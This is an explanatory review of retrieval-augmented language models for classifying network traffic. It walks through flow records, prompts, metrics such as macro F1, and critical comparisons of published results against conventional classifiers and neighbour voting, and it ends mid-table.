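# Retrieval-augmented language models for detecting anomalies in network traffic: what retrieval adds, and where it can mislead

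## How does a language model classify network traffic from retrieved examples?

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises alerts on suspected attacks. Most use hand-written rules or classifiers trained on past traffic. A newer design uses a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots. For each new connection, a search program finds similar past connections that have labels, such as "benign" or the name of an attack, and copies them into the model's prompt. The model then outputs a label for the new connection.

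The system retrieves examples because language models are poor at judging raw traffic numbers. *SERA-IDS* (Islam and Dina, 2026) attributes this to missing decision boundaries, meaning that small models have not reliably learned at what byte count or duration ordinary traffic becomes suspicious. The general method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), dates to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues on language tasks that need outside knowledge. A model's own knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training sets. The retrieved material comes from a separate collection, the retrieval corpus, which an operator can edit at any time without changing the model.

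### What a flow record contains

Recording every packet on a busy link takes a lot of hardware and storage, so network devices often keep summaries called flow records instead. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exchanging these summaries, defines a flow as the packets that pass one point in the network within some period and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the "5-tuple" of source and destination address, source and destination port, and transport protocol. A 5-tuple covers one direction of a connection, but the datasets that detection researchers use often join both directions in one record, and papers tend to call the record itself a "flow".

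Here is an invented one:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source and destination | 198.51.100.23 to 10.0.0.8 |
| Protocol and destination port | TCP, 22 |
| Duration | 2.1 seconds |
| Packets out / in | 14 / 13 |
| Bytes out / in | 1,980 / 2,540 |
| TCP flags | SYN, ACK, PSH, FIN |

Port 22 is where servers usually accept remote logins. The flags are markers in the packet headers that open a connection, acknowledge data, request its prompt delivery and close the connection. The record doesn't include what anyone typed, so it could describe an employee who got a password wrong and gave up, or one of ten thousand attempts by a password-guessing program.

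Real records are longer. Islam and Dina work with datasets that have 53 attributes per flow and keep 14 numerical ones, plus the port, protocol and flags. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, start from 83 and drop six that identify the particular connection, among them the addresses and the timestamp. There is a good reason for that. In a laboratory dataset the attacks may all come from the same few machines, and a detector that sees addresses can learn the machines and ignore the behaviour. (They list the ports among the dropped columns too, yet both ports reappear in the text that the model reads.)

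### Signatures, anomalies and known classes

Signature matching compares traffic with patterns that experts wrote for known attacks. Snort and Suricata, two widely used programs, work this way. A signature might fire when one address opens more than twenty login connections in a minute. The method needs little computation and is easy to explain, but it misses any attack that nobody has written a signature for.

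An anomaly detector instead builds a model of normal traffic and raises an alert on whatever deviates from it. The login above might trigger an alert just because nobody normally logs in from that address. The detector can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it cannot identify the type of attack, and many harmless events are also unusual. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* gives the connection of a new server as an example.

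Supervised classification learns from labelled traffic, so it can name an attack of a kind it has seen before. However, Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026) point out in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* that it needs labelled samples of every attack class it should recognise, and that such samples are scarce for new attacks.

*Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) groups supervised classifiers with signature systems under "misuse detection", because both recognise only the classes they were given. It treats the common practice of filing these classifiers under anomaly detection as a mistake. The retrieval literature still uses the term loosely. *Few-Shot Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2026) has it in its title, but the pipeline it describes retrieves labelled examples and asks a model to classify new traffic by them.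 In the system of Apurba and colleagues, the model must pick one of ten labels, nine attack types and "benign". An attack of any other type gets one of those ten anyway, or no valid label at all.

So "anomaly detection" in this field usually means sorting flows into known classes. *MalRAG* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one partial exception, because it allows the answer "novel" for traffic that resembles nothing in the corpus. But its system receives only flows that another IDS has already flagged as suspicious, and it works out what kind of malicious traffic they are. The other IDS has to tell attacks from ordinary traffic.

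### One flow through the procedure

To build the corpus from which examples are retrieved, someone has to collect past flows and label each one. Apurba and colleagues use 2,000 records, 200 for each of their ten classes. Because some attacks are rare, they draw these records from a training set that they have padded with synthetic flows, made by interpolating between real ones. The padded set has 50,000 records for worms (programs that spread by themselves), of which 197 are real, so a random draw of 200 would contain about one real worm flow. Luo and colleagues don't pad their data. They put 80% of each dataset's labelled flows into the corpus and test on the remaining 20%.

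To make traffic records searchable, systems usually convert them to text first. A fixed template writes each record as a line of field names and values, or as a sentence. *ReGAIN* (Shajarian, Marsh and colleagues, 2025) writes plain English sentences stating which host sent what to whom, when, and under which anomaly label. A small neural network then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. Islam and Dina use the same off-the-shelf network as *ReGAIN*, which produces 384 numbers per text.

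At this stage, Luo and colleagues store numerical vectors instead of text. They keep separate vectors for a flow's content, its packet lengths and the gaps between its packets, and search each kind on its own.

The embeddings go into a vector index, a data structure that quickly finds the stored vectors closest to a query. FAISS (Facebook AI Similarity Search) is a common choice.

When a new flow arrives, the program writes it out with the same template as the stored records, leaving off the label, and computes its embedding with the same model. The index then returns the *k* nearest records by the chosen distance measure. Most of these systems keep *k* small. Apurba and colleagues use five, Shajarian and colleagues use three to five, and Luo and colleagues fetch up to five for each of their three kinds of vector. *Few-Shot Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*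 reports its best results at 200, far more than the others use.

**Writing the prompt.** For the login flow in the table, with *k* set to three, the prompt might look like this:

```
You classify network flows. Here are past flows with known labels.

1. TCP, port 22, 2.3 s, packets 15 out / 13 in,
   bytes 2,060 out / 2,580 in.   Label: password guessing
2. TCP, port 22, 2.0 s, packets 14 out / 12 in,
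   bytes 1,950 out / 2,490 in.   Label: password guessing
3. TCP, port 22, 3.9 s, packets 17 out / 16 in,
   bytes 2,310 out / 2,900 in.   Label: benign

New flow: TCP, port 22, 2.1 s, packets 14 out / 13 in,
   bytes 1,980 out / 2,540 in.

Choose one: benign, password guessing, port scan, flood.
Answer with the label only.
```

The three labelled records are in-context examples. They influence only this answer and do not change the model's weights. Without them, the prompt would contain only instructions, a flow and a list of labels, and the task would be zero-shot classification.

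**Reading the label.** A sensible answer here is "password guessing". The two closest records both carry that label, and a vote among the neighbours that gives closer ones more weight would produce the same answer. To turn the model's reply into a verdict, Apurba and colleagues search it for the first valid class name and record "unknown" if they find none. This is crude, since a reply of "not benign" would count as benign, but their prompt demands only a label and they cap the reply at 32 tokens (word fragments). On a modest graphics card, the whole procedure took about 1.9 seconds per flow, nearly all of it in the language model. Embedding and search together took about 40 milliseconds.

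Other prompts require more than a label. Shajarian and colleagues ask the model for a verdict of attack, no attack or "undecidable", the identifiers of the records that support it, and one or two countermeasures. If the search finds too little good evidence, their program returns "undecidable" without asking the model for a judgement. They also tell the model to write assertively and avoid words like "might", so a report's confident tone doesn't indicate how strong the evidence was.

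Islam and Dina fill the corpus with rules instead of raw examples. They run a language model over labelled training flows, and each time it gets one wrong, they use a second prompt to turn the mistake into a rule containing a short description, thresholds on the flow's features, the correct class, and the class that the model confused it with. On one dataset this produced 7,326 usable rules. For a new flow, the program fetches up to five rules, each for a different class, checks which of their thresholds the flow meets, and gives the model the rules and the results. The model still decides from retrieved experience, but the rules state explicit conditions, so it no longer has to infer from raw examples which features matter.

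### Why anyone does it this way

The main advantage of classifying from retrieved examples is easier maintenance. A conventional classifier needs retraining before it can recognise a new type of attack. With retrieval, an operator adds some labelled records to the corpus, and the next search can find them. Luo and colleagues give this as the reason for leaving their language model frozen. The approach also suits the shortage of labels that Roszeitis and colleagues describe, since a handful of examples may be enough to fill a prompt but far too few to train a network.

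Someone still has to recognise the first instances of a new attack and label them correctly, and until then the corpus has no examples of it to retrieve. Adding new classes this way also doesn't require a language model. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* counts among the established techniques, can also recognise a new class once someone adds records for it.

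The language model more plausibly adds an explanation. Its output can cite a flow's resemblance to records 1 and 2 as the reason for suspecting password guessing, and an analyst can open those records and check. Rule-based alerts offer something similar, but many neural networks return only a label and a score. A citation shows that a record was in the prompt and that the model mentioned it, but even a fluent justification doesn't establish whether the record determined the answer.

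Small models also let an organisation classify traffic on its own hardware, without sending the data to an outside company or paying it for every flow. Islam and Dina use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Retrieving cases and retrieving documents

"RAG for intrusion detection" also refers to systems that use retrieval only after detection. In *From Detection to Response*, Islam and Saha (2026) classify each flow with three neural networks, one each for benign traffic, denial-of-service attacks (which swamp a target with traffic) and distributed denial-of-service attacks (which do so from many machines at once). The system then searches guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and a language model uses the retrieved passages to write a report on how to respond.

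If the search in Islam and Saha's system returns the wrong passage, the advice gets worse but the verdict doesn't change. In a system like that of Apurba and colleagues, retrieving the wrong past flows may change the verdict itself. High detection accuracy in a system like Islam and Saha's is not evidence that retrieval improves detection, because the neural networks produce the verdicts.

Some systems do both. Shajarian and colleagues keep separate collections of traffic summaries, labelled anomalies, and reference material such as rules of thumb for detection, and the model can draw on all three for a single classification.

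### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 250 are attacks.

| | Flagged as attack | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 250 attack flows | 200 | 50 |
| 9,750 benign flows | 100 | 9,650 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 9,850 out of 10,000, or 98.5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 200 out of 300, or 67%. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector finds, 200 out of 250, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it wrongly flags, 100 out of 9,750, or about 1%.

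The F1 score combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for the attack class is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. The F1 for the benign class is 0.99, and macro F1, the plain average over the classes, is 0.86.

Now compare a "detector" that answers "benign" every time:

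| | Detector above | Always "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Precision (attacks) | 67% | undefined, no alerts |
| Recall (attacks) | 80% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 0% |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The two classifiers differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, although the second detects no attacks. The proportions are realistic for a benchmark. In the dataset that Apurba and colleagues use, 97.47% of 3.5 million flows are benign, so always answering "benign" is 97.47% accurate. Macro F1 reveals the problem because it gives every class equal weight, and the score is lower when there are more classes. With ten classes, a classifier that always answers "benign" scores zero on nine of them, and its macro F1 drops to about 0.10. The only neural network among the three classifiers they trained for comparison ended up always answering "benign", with a macro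 F1 of 0.0987.

Precision can be low even when accuracy and recall are high. In one test, Shajarian and colleagues looked for ping floods, which overwhelm a machine with requests for a reply. Their system found all 356 attack instances and reached 97.56% accuracy, but it also flagged 122 benign instances, so about a quarter of its alerts were false.

Macro F1 weights every class equally, so a few chance hits or misses on a rare class can noticeably change the score. Apurba and colleagues tested their comparison classifiers on 708,049 flows, of which only 49 were worms, yet the worm class accounts for a tenth of the score.

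The false-positive rate needs the most care because papers with several attack classes compute it in different ways. The neural network that always answered "benign" never raised an alert, so its rate is zero by the definition above, but Apurba and colleagues list it at 0.10. They treat each of the ten classes, including "benign", in turn as the one to detect, and average the results. Every attack the network labels "benign" counts as a false positive for that class, so "benign" has a rate of 1 and the other nine classes have a rate of 0. For their own retrieval system, they pool the counts over all classes instead, and they warn that the two kinds of figure are not strictly comparable. An analyst can't use either figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect from ordinary traffic.

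## How much does retrieval improve detection?

Two research groups have each run the same language model on the same traffic with and without retrieved material. Retrieval raised macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, by between 0.39 and 0.97. But on several of these tests the model without retrieval did no better than guessing, so a large gain doesn't imply a good detector. Compared with conventional classifiers trained on labelled flows, the retrieval systems range from slightly better to much worse.

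### The first experiments, in 2024

Researchers put labelled traffic into prompts before they added retrieval. In *Large Language Models in Wireless Application Design*, Zhang, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each traffic flow was malicious, using a dataset with nine types of distributed denial-of-service attack. They included a few labelled examples in the prompt without searching for ones similar to the flow. With ten examples, GPT-4 reached more than 95% accuracy and F1 on different attack types.

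The reported gain over GPT-4 without examples is about 90%. This is probably a relative gain, because a rise of 90 percentage points would mean that GPT-4 began at about 5% on a yes/no question. A relative gain would mean it began at about 50%, no better than guessing if half the flows were attacks. The paper doesn't state how many flows were tested, so it's hard to know how reliable the 95% result is.

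In *Integrating Large Language Models with Internet of Things Applications*, Zong, Hekmati and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval by giving one version of a GPT-3.5 detector randomly chosen examples and another the stored examples most similar to the new flow. They used one afternoon of denial-of-service traffic from the public dataset CICIDS2017 and reduced each flow to four features. With few examples, the version given similar ones was the strongest of the language models they tried, reaching 87.6% accuracy with ten. They also fine-tuned an older OpenAI model, adjusting its weights on labelled flows. It did worst of all until it had more than 40 examples, then overtook the others and reached 94.9% with 70.

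This is an early sign that similar examples help more than random ones, at least when there is room for only a few. The test used about the easiest version of the problem, distinguishing one attack type from benign traffic. The conventional baseline was a neural network with one layer of 20 neurons, trained on the same few dozen flows, and most classifiers would struggle with so little data.

### MalRAG with and without its corpus

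The most direct test of retrieval comes from Luo and colleagues. Their system, MalRAG, uses Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and leaves its weights alone. They tested it on three public collections of recorded traffic:

- CTU-13, with seven families of malware, such as Neris and Rbot.
- USTC-2016, with ten malware families and ten ordinary applications, such as Gmail and Skype.
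- DAPT-2020, with ten kinds of attack, such as password guessing and network scans.

Before building the corpus they scrambled addresses, ports and similar identifiers, so that the system couldn't simply recognise a machine. They repeated the 80/20 split between corpus and test flows five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Then they removed one component at a time to see what each was worth. These are the macro F1 scores:

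| | CTU-13 | USTC-2016 | DAPT-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Retrieval, but weak matches stay in the prompt | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Retrieval, but no advice on how to use the matches | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Full system, in the component test | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Full system, in the main results | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Best of eight trained classifiers | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

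Retrieval accounts for nearly all of the performance. Discarding weak matches adds 0.01 or 0.02, and the advice in the prompt adds 0.03 or 0.04.

The full system has two rows because Luo and colleagues report two different scores for it on each of CTU-13 and DAPT-2020. The differences are tiny compared with the effect of retrieval, but they change MalRAG's lead over the best trained classifier. On CTU-13 the lead is 0.054 in the main results and 0.016 in the component test, and on DAPT-2020 it is 0.008 or 0.024. So these numbers are good evidence that retrieval makes the language model a much better detector, but much weaker evidence that the combination beats a neural network built for traffic.

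The scores also measure identification rather than detection. MalRAG classifies flows that another IDS has already flagged. The CTU-13 and DAPT-2020 tests have no class for ordinary traffic, so they can't measure false alarms.

The run without retrieval may also understate what the model can do alone. MalRAG's prompt instructs the model to reason strictly from the retrieved records and to answer "novel" if none is similar enough. Luo and colleagues describe all the variants as sharing the same prompt construction. If the no-retrieval variant kept those two instructions, a model that followed them would have answered "novel" to nearly everything, which counts as wrong on a test of known classes. The score of 0.02 on USTC-2016 is consistent with this, since random guessing among 20 equally common classes would score about 0.05, and half the classes are familiar applications that a model might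 sometimes recognise.

### Why the zero-shot baseline is so weak

Even with a fair prompt, a language model would have trouble with these labels. Neris and Murlo are names that security researchers gave to malware, and a list of packet sizes contains no clue to them. In one of MalRAG's sample prompts, two retrieved records have packet lengths beginning −131, 326, −131 and −131, 327, −131, and both are labelled "Neris". A model given a new flow that starts with the same numbers can copy the label. Without those records, it would have to know what Neris traffic looks like, byte by byte, so a zero-shot test on such labels mostly measures whether the model has memorised the traffic patterns of named malware.

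This can't be the whole explanation, because the no-retrieval score is highest on CTU-13, where every label is a malware name. The payload bytes in the prompt may have contained clues to the label. The model also scored only 0.30 on DAPT-2020, even though labels there, such as "SQL injection", describe the attack.

Plain names didn't help a stronger commercial model either. In *MA-IDS*, Islam, Jaimes and Dina (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two collections of traffic from internet-connected devices. The first has four classes: benign, denial of service, distributed denial of service and reconnaissance. GPT-4o was right 21.6% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. It missed every distributed attack, which is understandable because the two kinds of denial of service differ in how many machines take part, and a record of one connection doesn't contain that. On the second collection, with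 nine classes, it was right 13.3% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing.

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, looked at what small models do when they fail. The task was only to separate attacks from benign flows in UNSW-NB15, a widely used benchmark. They report that zero-shot models often gave the same answer to every flow, and their scores let a reader check this. If a model always gives one answer, and a share *p* of the flows really has that label, then accuracy is *p* and macro F1 is

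macro F1 = p / (1 + p)

If a two-class detector gives every input the same label, its macro F1 is a/(1 + a), where a is its accuracy. This formula gives 0.083 for Mistral 7B, which had 9% accuracy, and 0.313 for Qwen 2.5 3B, which had 45.5%. These are exactly the macro F1 scores in the paper, so neither model was distinguishing anomalous traffic from normal traffic.

Better prompts improved detection without retrieval. Rehman and colleagues put true-or-false flags at the top of each prompt, such as whether one side sent far more data than the other, and added instructions on how to read them. A 7-billion-parameter model then reached a macro F1 of 0.78 on 200 flows. Studies that compare models with and without retrieval don't give the model without retrieval this kind of help, so better prompts alone might achieve some of the gains they credit to retrieval.

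The advice didn't hold up on larger tests, though. On 2,000 flows, accuracy fell to 50%. Tuning the alert threshold let the model catch all 849 attacks in a test of 1,700 flows, but only by flagging 1,599 of the flows. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was about 95% accurate on the benchmark's full test set.

All of these zero-shot scores belong to models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better.

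### Retrieved rules against a conventional classifier

Islam and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with retrieval. To build the corpus, they ran GPT-4o over 50,000 labelled flows from each collection and had a second copy of the model write rules after each mistake. They then froze the corpus and tested on 20,000 other flows, with equal numbers from each class.

| Macro F1 | Four classes (NF-BoT-IoT) | Nine classes (NF-ToN-IoT) |
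|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved rules | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.93 |

A support vector machine, a standard classifier dating from the 1990s, separates classes by finding the widest gap between them. GPT-4o drawing on 50,000 flows scores 0.01 higher than the support vector machine on the easier task and 0.08 lower on the harder one.

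The bottom row is the more informative comparison because the support vector machine also learned from labels. GPT-4o alone had no labels, while GPT-4o with rules benefited from 50,000, so a big difference between them was almost inevitable.

These results call for some caution. The 14 features include IP addresses, which can identify the attacking machines. The macro F1 of 88.60% listed for another classifier, AdaBoost, also looks like a copying error. It matches the support vector machine's score, and macro F1 can't be higher than the average of precision and recall, which are 67.58% and 70.00% for AdaBoost.

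### Attack types that the model never trained on

Retrieval's main appeal is that an operator can add a new attack type to the corpus without retraining the model. Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage (2026) tested something close to this in *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on 24 classes of traffic from the CICIoT2023 dataset and left ten other attack types out of training. They then put 700 labelled records of each excluded type in the corpus, retrieved the three nearest records for each new flow, and tested on 3,000 flows.

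The model was right 42.6% of the time, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Two kinds of flooding attack had F1 scores of 0.95, while the other eight classes, including malware backdoors and SQL injection, scored between 0.18 and 0.37. The per-class results imply an accuracy of about 29% on those eight, where guessing among eight would give 12.5%.

Sudasinghe and colleagues call this zero-shot detection of unseen attacks, but the prompts contain labelled examples, often of the correct attack. They also don't compare it with a conventional classifier trained on the same 7,000 corpus records, which would take seconds to run and would show whether retrieval was a good use of those labels. On the 24 ordinary classes, they did compare the fine-tuned model, without retrieval, with a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The language model had an F1 of 0.712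 and the random forest had 0.716. The whole test took the random forest a fraction of a second and the language model almost four minutes.

### A perfect score on a small test

The highest accuracy in this literature comes from *Few-Shot Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, a paper from North Carolina A&T State University. Google's Gemma3 4B reached an accuracy of 1.0 with 200 retrieved examples in the prompt, and Mistral 7B reached 0.98. The embeddings came from MPNet, a general-purpose text model.

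The abstract gives running times for 50 samples, 23.5 seconds for Gemma and 66.7 seconds for Mistral. If the accuracy figures come from the same 50 samples, an accuracy of 0.98 means 49 correct answers, and the two models' accuracy differs by one flow.

A detector that is wrong on almost 6% of flows could plausibly get 50 correct answers in a row. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in 50 independent flows is (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 0.058. For Mistral, which made one error, an error rate of about 9% is plausible by the same reasoning. The bound on false alarms is looser because only benign flows can produce them. With 25 benign flows in the test, a false-positive rate of 11% would be compatible with a perfect result.

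A larger test would settle this easily. With no errors in 3,000 flows, the bound would drop to about 0.1%.

### RAG-IDS against tree classifiers

Apurba and colleagues got a far worse result. Their paper is mainly about defending the corpus against tampering, which may be why they are unusually frank about how the detector performs on clean data. Their system, RAG-IDS, uses Mistral 7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and searches its 2,000 records by both embedding similarity and keyword matching.

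For the comparison they drew 499 test flows, about 50 from each of the ten classes, and repeated the test with three random seeds. On the same flows, the macro F1 scores were:

| | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| RAG-IDS | 0.270 |
| Random forest | 0.632 |
| XGBoost | 0.678 |

The scores varied by only about 0.02 between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

In an earlier test with 200 flows, RAG-IDS scored only 0.124. Its reported accuracy of 17.44% seems to exclude the 28 flows (14%) for which the system returned "unknown", since 30 correct answers out of the remaining 172 would give that figure. Over all 200 flows, accuracy would be 15%, compared with 10% for guessing.

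All three systems were tested on the same questions, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the tree classifiers were trained on 3.2 million flows, some of them synthetic, while RAG-IDS had only 2,000 records to search. Training an XGBoost model on those 2,000 records would have shown how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the amount of data, but Apurba and colleagues didn't do this. They also didn't run Mistral without retrieval, so we can't tell from the study whether the retrieved records helped.

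The mix of test flows can change a score considerably. The same XGBoost model that scored 0.678 on these 499 flows scored 0.475 on the full test set, where almost all the traffic is benign. A few false worm alerts do little harm to precision when 49 of 499 flows are worms, but when only 49 of 708,049 are, false alerts can easily outnumber the real worms. Macro F1 scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the tests have a similar mix of classes.

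### What separates the strong results from the weak one

The obvious suspect is the language model, since MalRAG's has 32 billion parameters and RAG-IDS's has 7 billion. But Luo and colleagues also tried smaller models in the same system, including a slightly newer version of the same Mistral 7B. That makes a fairly close comparison possible:

| | MalRAG with Mistral 7B | RAG-IDS |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 80% of each dataset's labelled flows | 2,000 flows, some synthetic |
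| Contents of a record | Payload bytes, packet lengths, gaps between packets | 77 summary statistics, written as text |
| Records in the prompt | Up to 15 | 5 |
| Macro F1 | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Best trained classifier on the same test | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.68 |

The choice of language model matters somewhat. In MalRAG's main results, moving from Mistral 7B to Qwen3-32B adds 0.09 to 0.17 across its datasets. This is much less than the gap between the two columns, so most of that gap must come from the data and the search.

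RAG-IDS scores lower than MalRAG partly because its task is harder. XGBoost reaches only 0.68 on the ten RAG-IDS classes even after training on millions of flows, while trained networks reach 0.88 or more on MalRAG's datasets. Some attack types in the RAG-IDS data probably look alike in summary statistics, so no detector could tell them apart from those records. Even so, RAG-IDS falls much further below the best conventional method on its data than MalRAG does with the same model.

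Luo and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 0.87 on CTU-13 using only flow statistics, so the approach can work with summary statistics. However, the malware families in CTU-13 may just be easier to tell apart than the attack types in the RAG-IDS data.

The search is a more likely cause. In the 200-flow test, only 19% of queries to RAG-IDS had even one record of the correct class among the five retrieved. Even a capable model will usually be wrong if it follows such examples. The poor retrieval may come from the text embeddings or from the small, partly synthetic corpus, but the experiment did not vary these separately, so their effects can't be told apart.

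The last difference is how closely the test flows resemble the corpus. MalRAG randomly splits the same recordings into corpus and test flows, and a corpus with 80% of a recording probably contains near-copies of many test flows, as the Neris example suggests. RAG-IDS also draws both from one dataset, but with 200 records per class, near-copies are much less likely. Some of MalRAG's advantage may therefore come from a kind of data leakage. If so, the advantage would shrink on a network whose traffic isn't in the corpus.

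## Does the language model add anything to the labels of the nearest records?

If the corpus holds labeled near-copies of a new flow, a short program could classify the flow from those labels without a language model. Comparing a detector with such a program would show how much the model contributes, but the main traffic studies don't include this comparison. The best evidence comes from other kinds of data.

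### Voting among the neighbours

The simplest program of this kind outputs the most common label among the *k* nearest records. A distance-weighted vote gives closer records more influence. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses the common version, which weights each neighbour's vote by 1/*d*, where *d* is its distance from the new record, and outputs the label with the largest total weight.

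Suppose a search returns these eight records:

| Neighbour | Label | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | benign | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | benign | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | attack | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | attack | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | attack | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 7 | attack | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 8 | attack | 1.0 | 1 |

A plain majority vote gives "attack" by five to three, but the weighted vote gives "benign" by 19 to 7.9. The closest record contributes more than half of the benign total, though "benign" would still win without it, by 9 to 7.9. The weighted rule relies on the assumption that one very similar record is better evidence than several moderately similar ones.

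The totals also provide a score, so an operator can choose when the program raises an alert. This isn't possible with a language model that returns only a label. Attack records hold 29% of the weight here, so an operator who would rather check a false alarm than miss an attack could set the alert threshold at 25%.

A record identical to the new one has a distance of zero, which can't be divided by, so Wang and colleagues base the verdict only on exact matches when there are any. Exact matches should be common in traffic, because a scanning tool may open thousands of nearly identical connections.

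Label consensus is the share of neighbours that have the most common label, which is 5/8 in the example. It ignores distance, so it measures only how much the neighbours agree.

### The same eight neighbours, with and without a model

Wang and colleagues gave the vote and a language model the same neighbours. They used 19 public tabular datasets, whose records have a fixed set of fields, as flow records do. The datasets cover subjects such as medicine, finance and software engineering, and each has between 768 and 19,020 records with 6 to 57 features.

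They split each dataset at random five times, with 80% of the records as the corpus, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For each test record, a program found the eight nearest records in the corpus. The prompt listed these with their labels but not their distances, nearest first, followed by the test record. The model had to answer with a class number, without reasoning first.

| | Mean accuracy | Difference from the vote | 95% interval for the difference |
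|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-weighted vote | 85.50% | | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.26% | −0.24 | −1.12 to +0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.57% | −1.93 | −3.31 to −0.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.55% | −1.95 | −3.30 to −0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.97% | −3.53 | −5.42 to −1.84 |

The best model, Gemma 3 27B, was 0.24 points less accurate than the vote, a gap that chance could easily explain. The whole deficit comes from a small diabetes dataset, with 77 test records in each split, where the model was six points less accurate. Averaged over the other 18 datasets, it was 0.08 points more accurate than the vote. The other three models were two to four points less accurate than the vote, and chance is unlikely to explain those gaps.

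Gemma 3 27B sometimes changed the vote's verdict, but its changes were wrong about as often as they were right. Averaged over the datasets, it corrected a wrong vote on 3.2% of records and overturned a correct one on 3.4%.

When only four of the eight neighbours agreed on a label, the lowest consensus that Wang and colleagues report, three of the four models beat the neighbours' vote, Gemma 3 27B by 3.6 points. When five to seven agreed, the vote beat all four models. Qwen3 8B did worst, trailing by 9.9 points when five agreed. When all eight agreed, the models almost always gave the same label as the neighbours, and the difference was close to zero.

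When the neighbours' labels split evenly, they contain little information, so anything the model can learn from the features helps. When six out of eight neighbours agree, the majority is usually right, and a model that overrules it introduces more errors than it corrects.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the test records by their average distance from their neighbours. Among records with a consensus of 4/8 or lower, Gemma 3 27B beat the vote by 8.1 points in the nearest fifth, and all four models beat it in the middle fifth. In the farthest fifth, all four did worse than the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 points. Closer neighbours didn't consistently bring larger gains.

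These subgroups can be very small. Two of the datasets had no record with a consensus of 4/8 in one of the five splits. I therefore trust the direction of the result more than the size of the gains.

An operator would most like the model's own judgement to help with new kinds of attack. These attacks probably have no close neighbours, so the loss on distant neighbours is a reason to doubt that the model will help.

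The result held under several changes to the set-up. Wang and colleagues tried four and sixteen neighbours as well as eight, with seven corpus sizes for each, and the vote had the highest mean accuracy in 19 of the 21 combinations. Gemma 3 12B did better in the other two, which used sixteen neighbours and a corpus of 16 or 32 records. They also rewrote the records as sentences and added classification rules that a model had extracted from the training data. This raised Qwen3 8B's score by up to 3.5 points, but the vote still led. Neither a different measure of similarity nor a more even mix of labels among the examples gave the models a consistent advantage.

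### Limits of the comparison

None of the 19 datasets contains network traffic. The closest are one on phishing websites and one on spam email, and both describe content. On the phishing data, the vote reached 96.9%, Gemma 3 27B 96.7% and Qwen3 8B only 86.7%. On the spam data, Qwen3 32B reached 91.6% and the vote 91.3%.

Network traffic could shift the result in either direction. If the corpus is full of near-copies, the nearest records would often all have the same label, and the model has nothing to add in those cases. But some attacks look like ordinary traffic in summary statistics, so their nearest records would often have different labels, which is where the better models gained.

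The comparison also depends on the measure, and Wang and colleagues report accuracy instead of macro F1. On a dataset about machine failures, the vote scored exactly 96.60% with 16, 32 and 64 records in the corpus, probably because it answered "no failure" every time. The models did worse at those sizes, possibly because they sometimes predicted a failure. On mostly benign traffic, a vote could also get high accuracy by labeling every record benign.

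The models were also at a disadvantage because they had to answer immediately, without the distances that the vote used. All four were open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### What a weak model loses

In traffic research, the closest thing to a test of the model's contribution is an experiment by Luo and colleagues. They ran MalRAG with eight different language models, all with the same search and the same prompt design. This table gives the recall, averaged over the classes in each dataset:

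| | USTC-2016 | CTU-13 | DAPT-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| ChatGLM4-9B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
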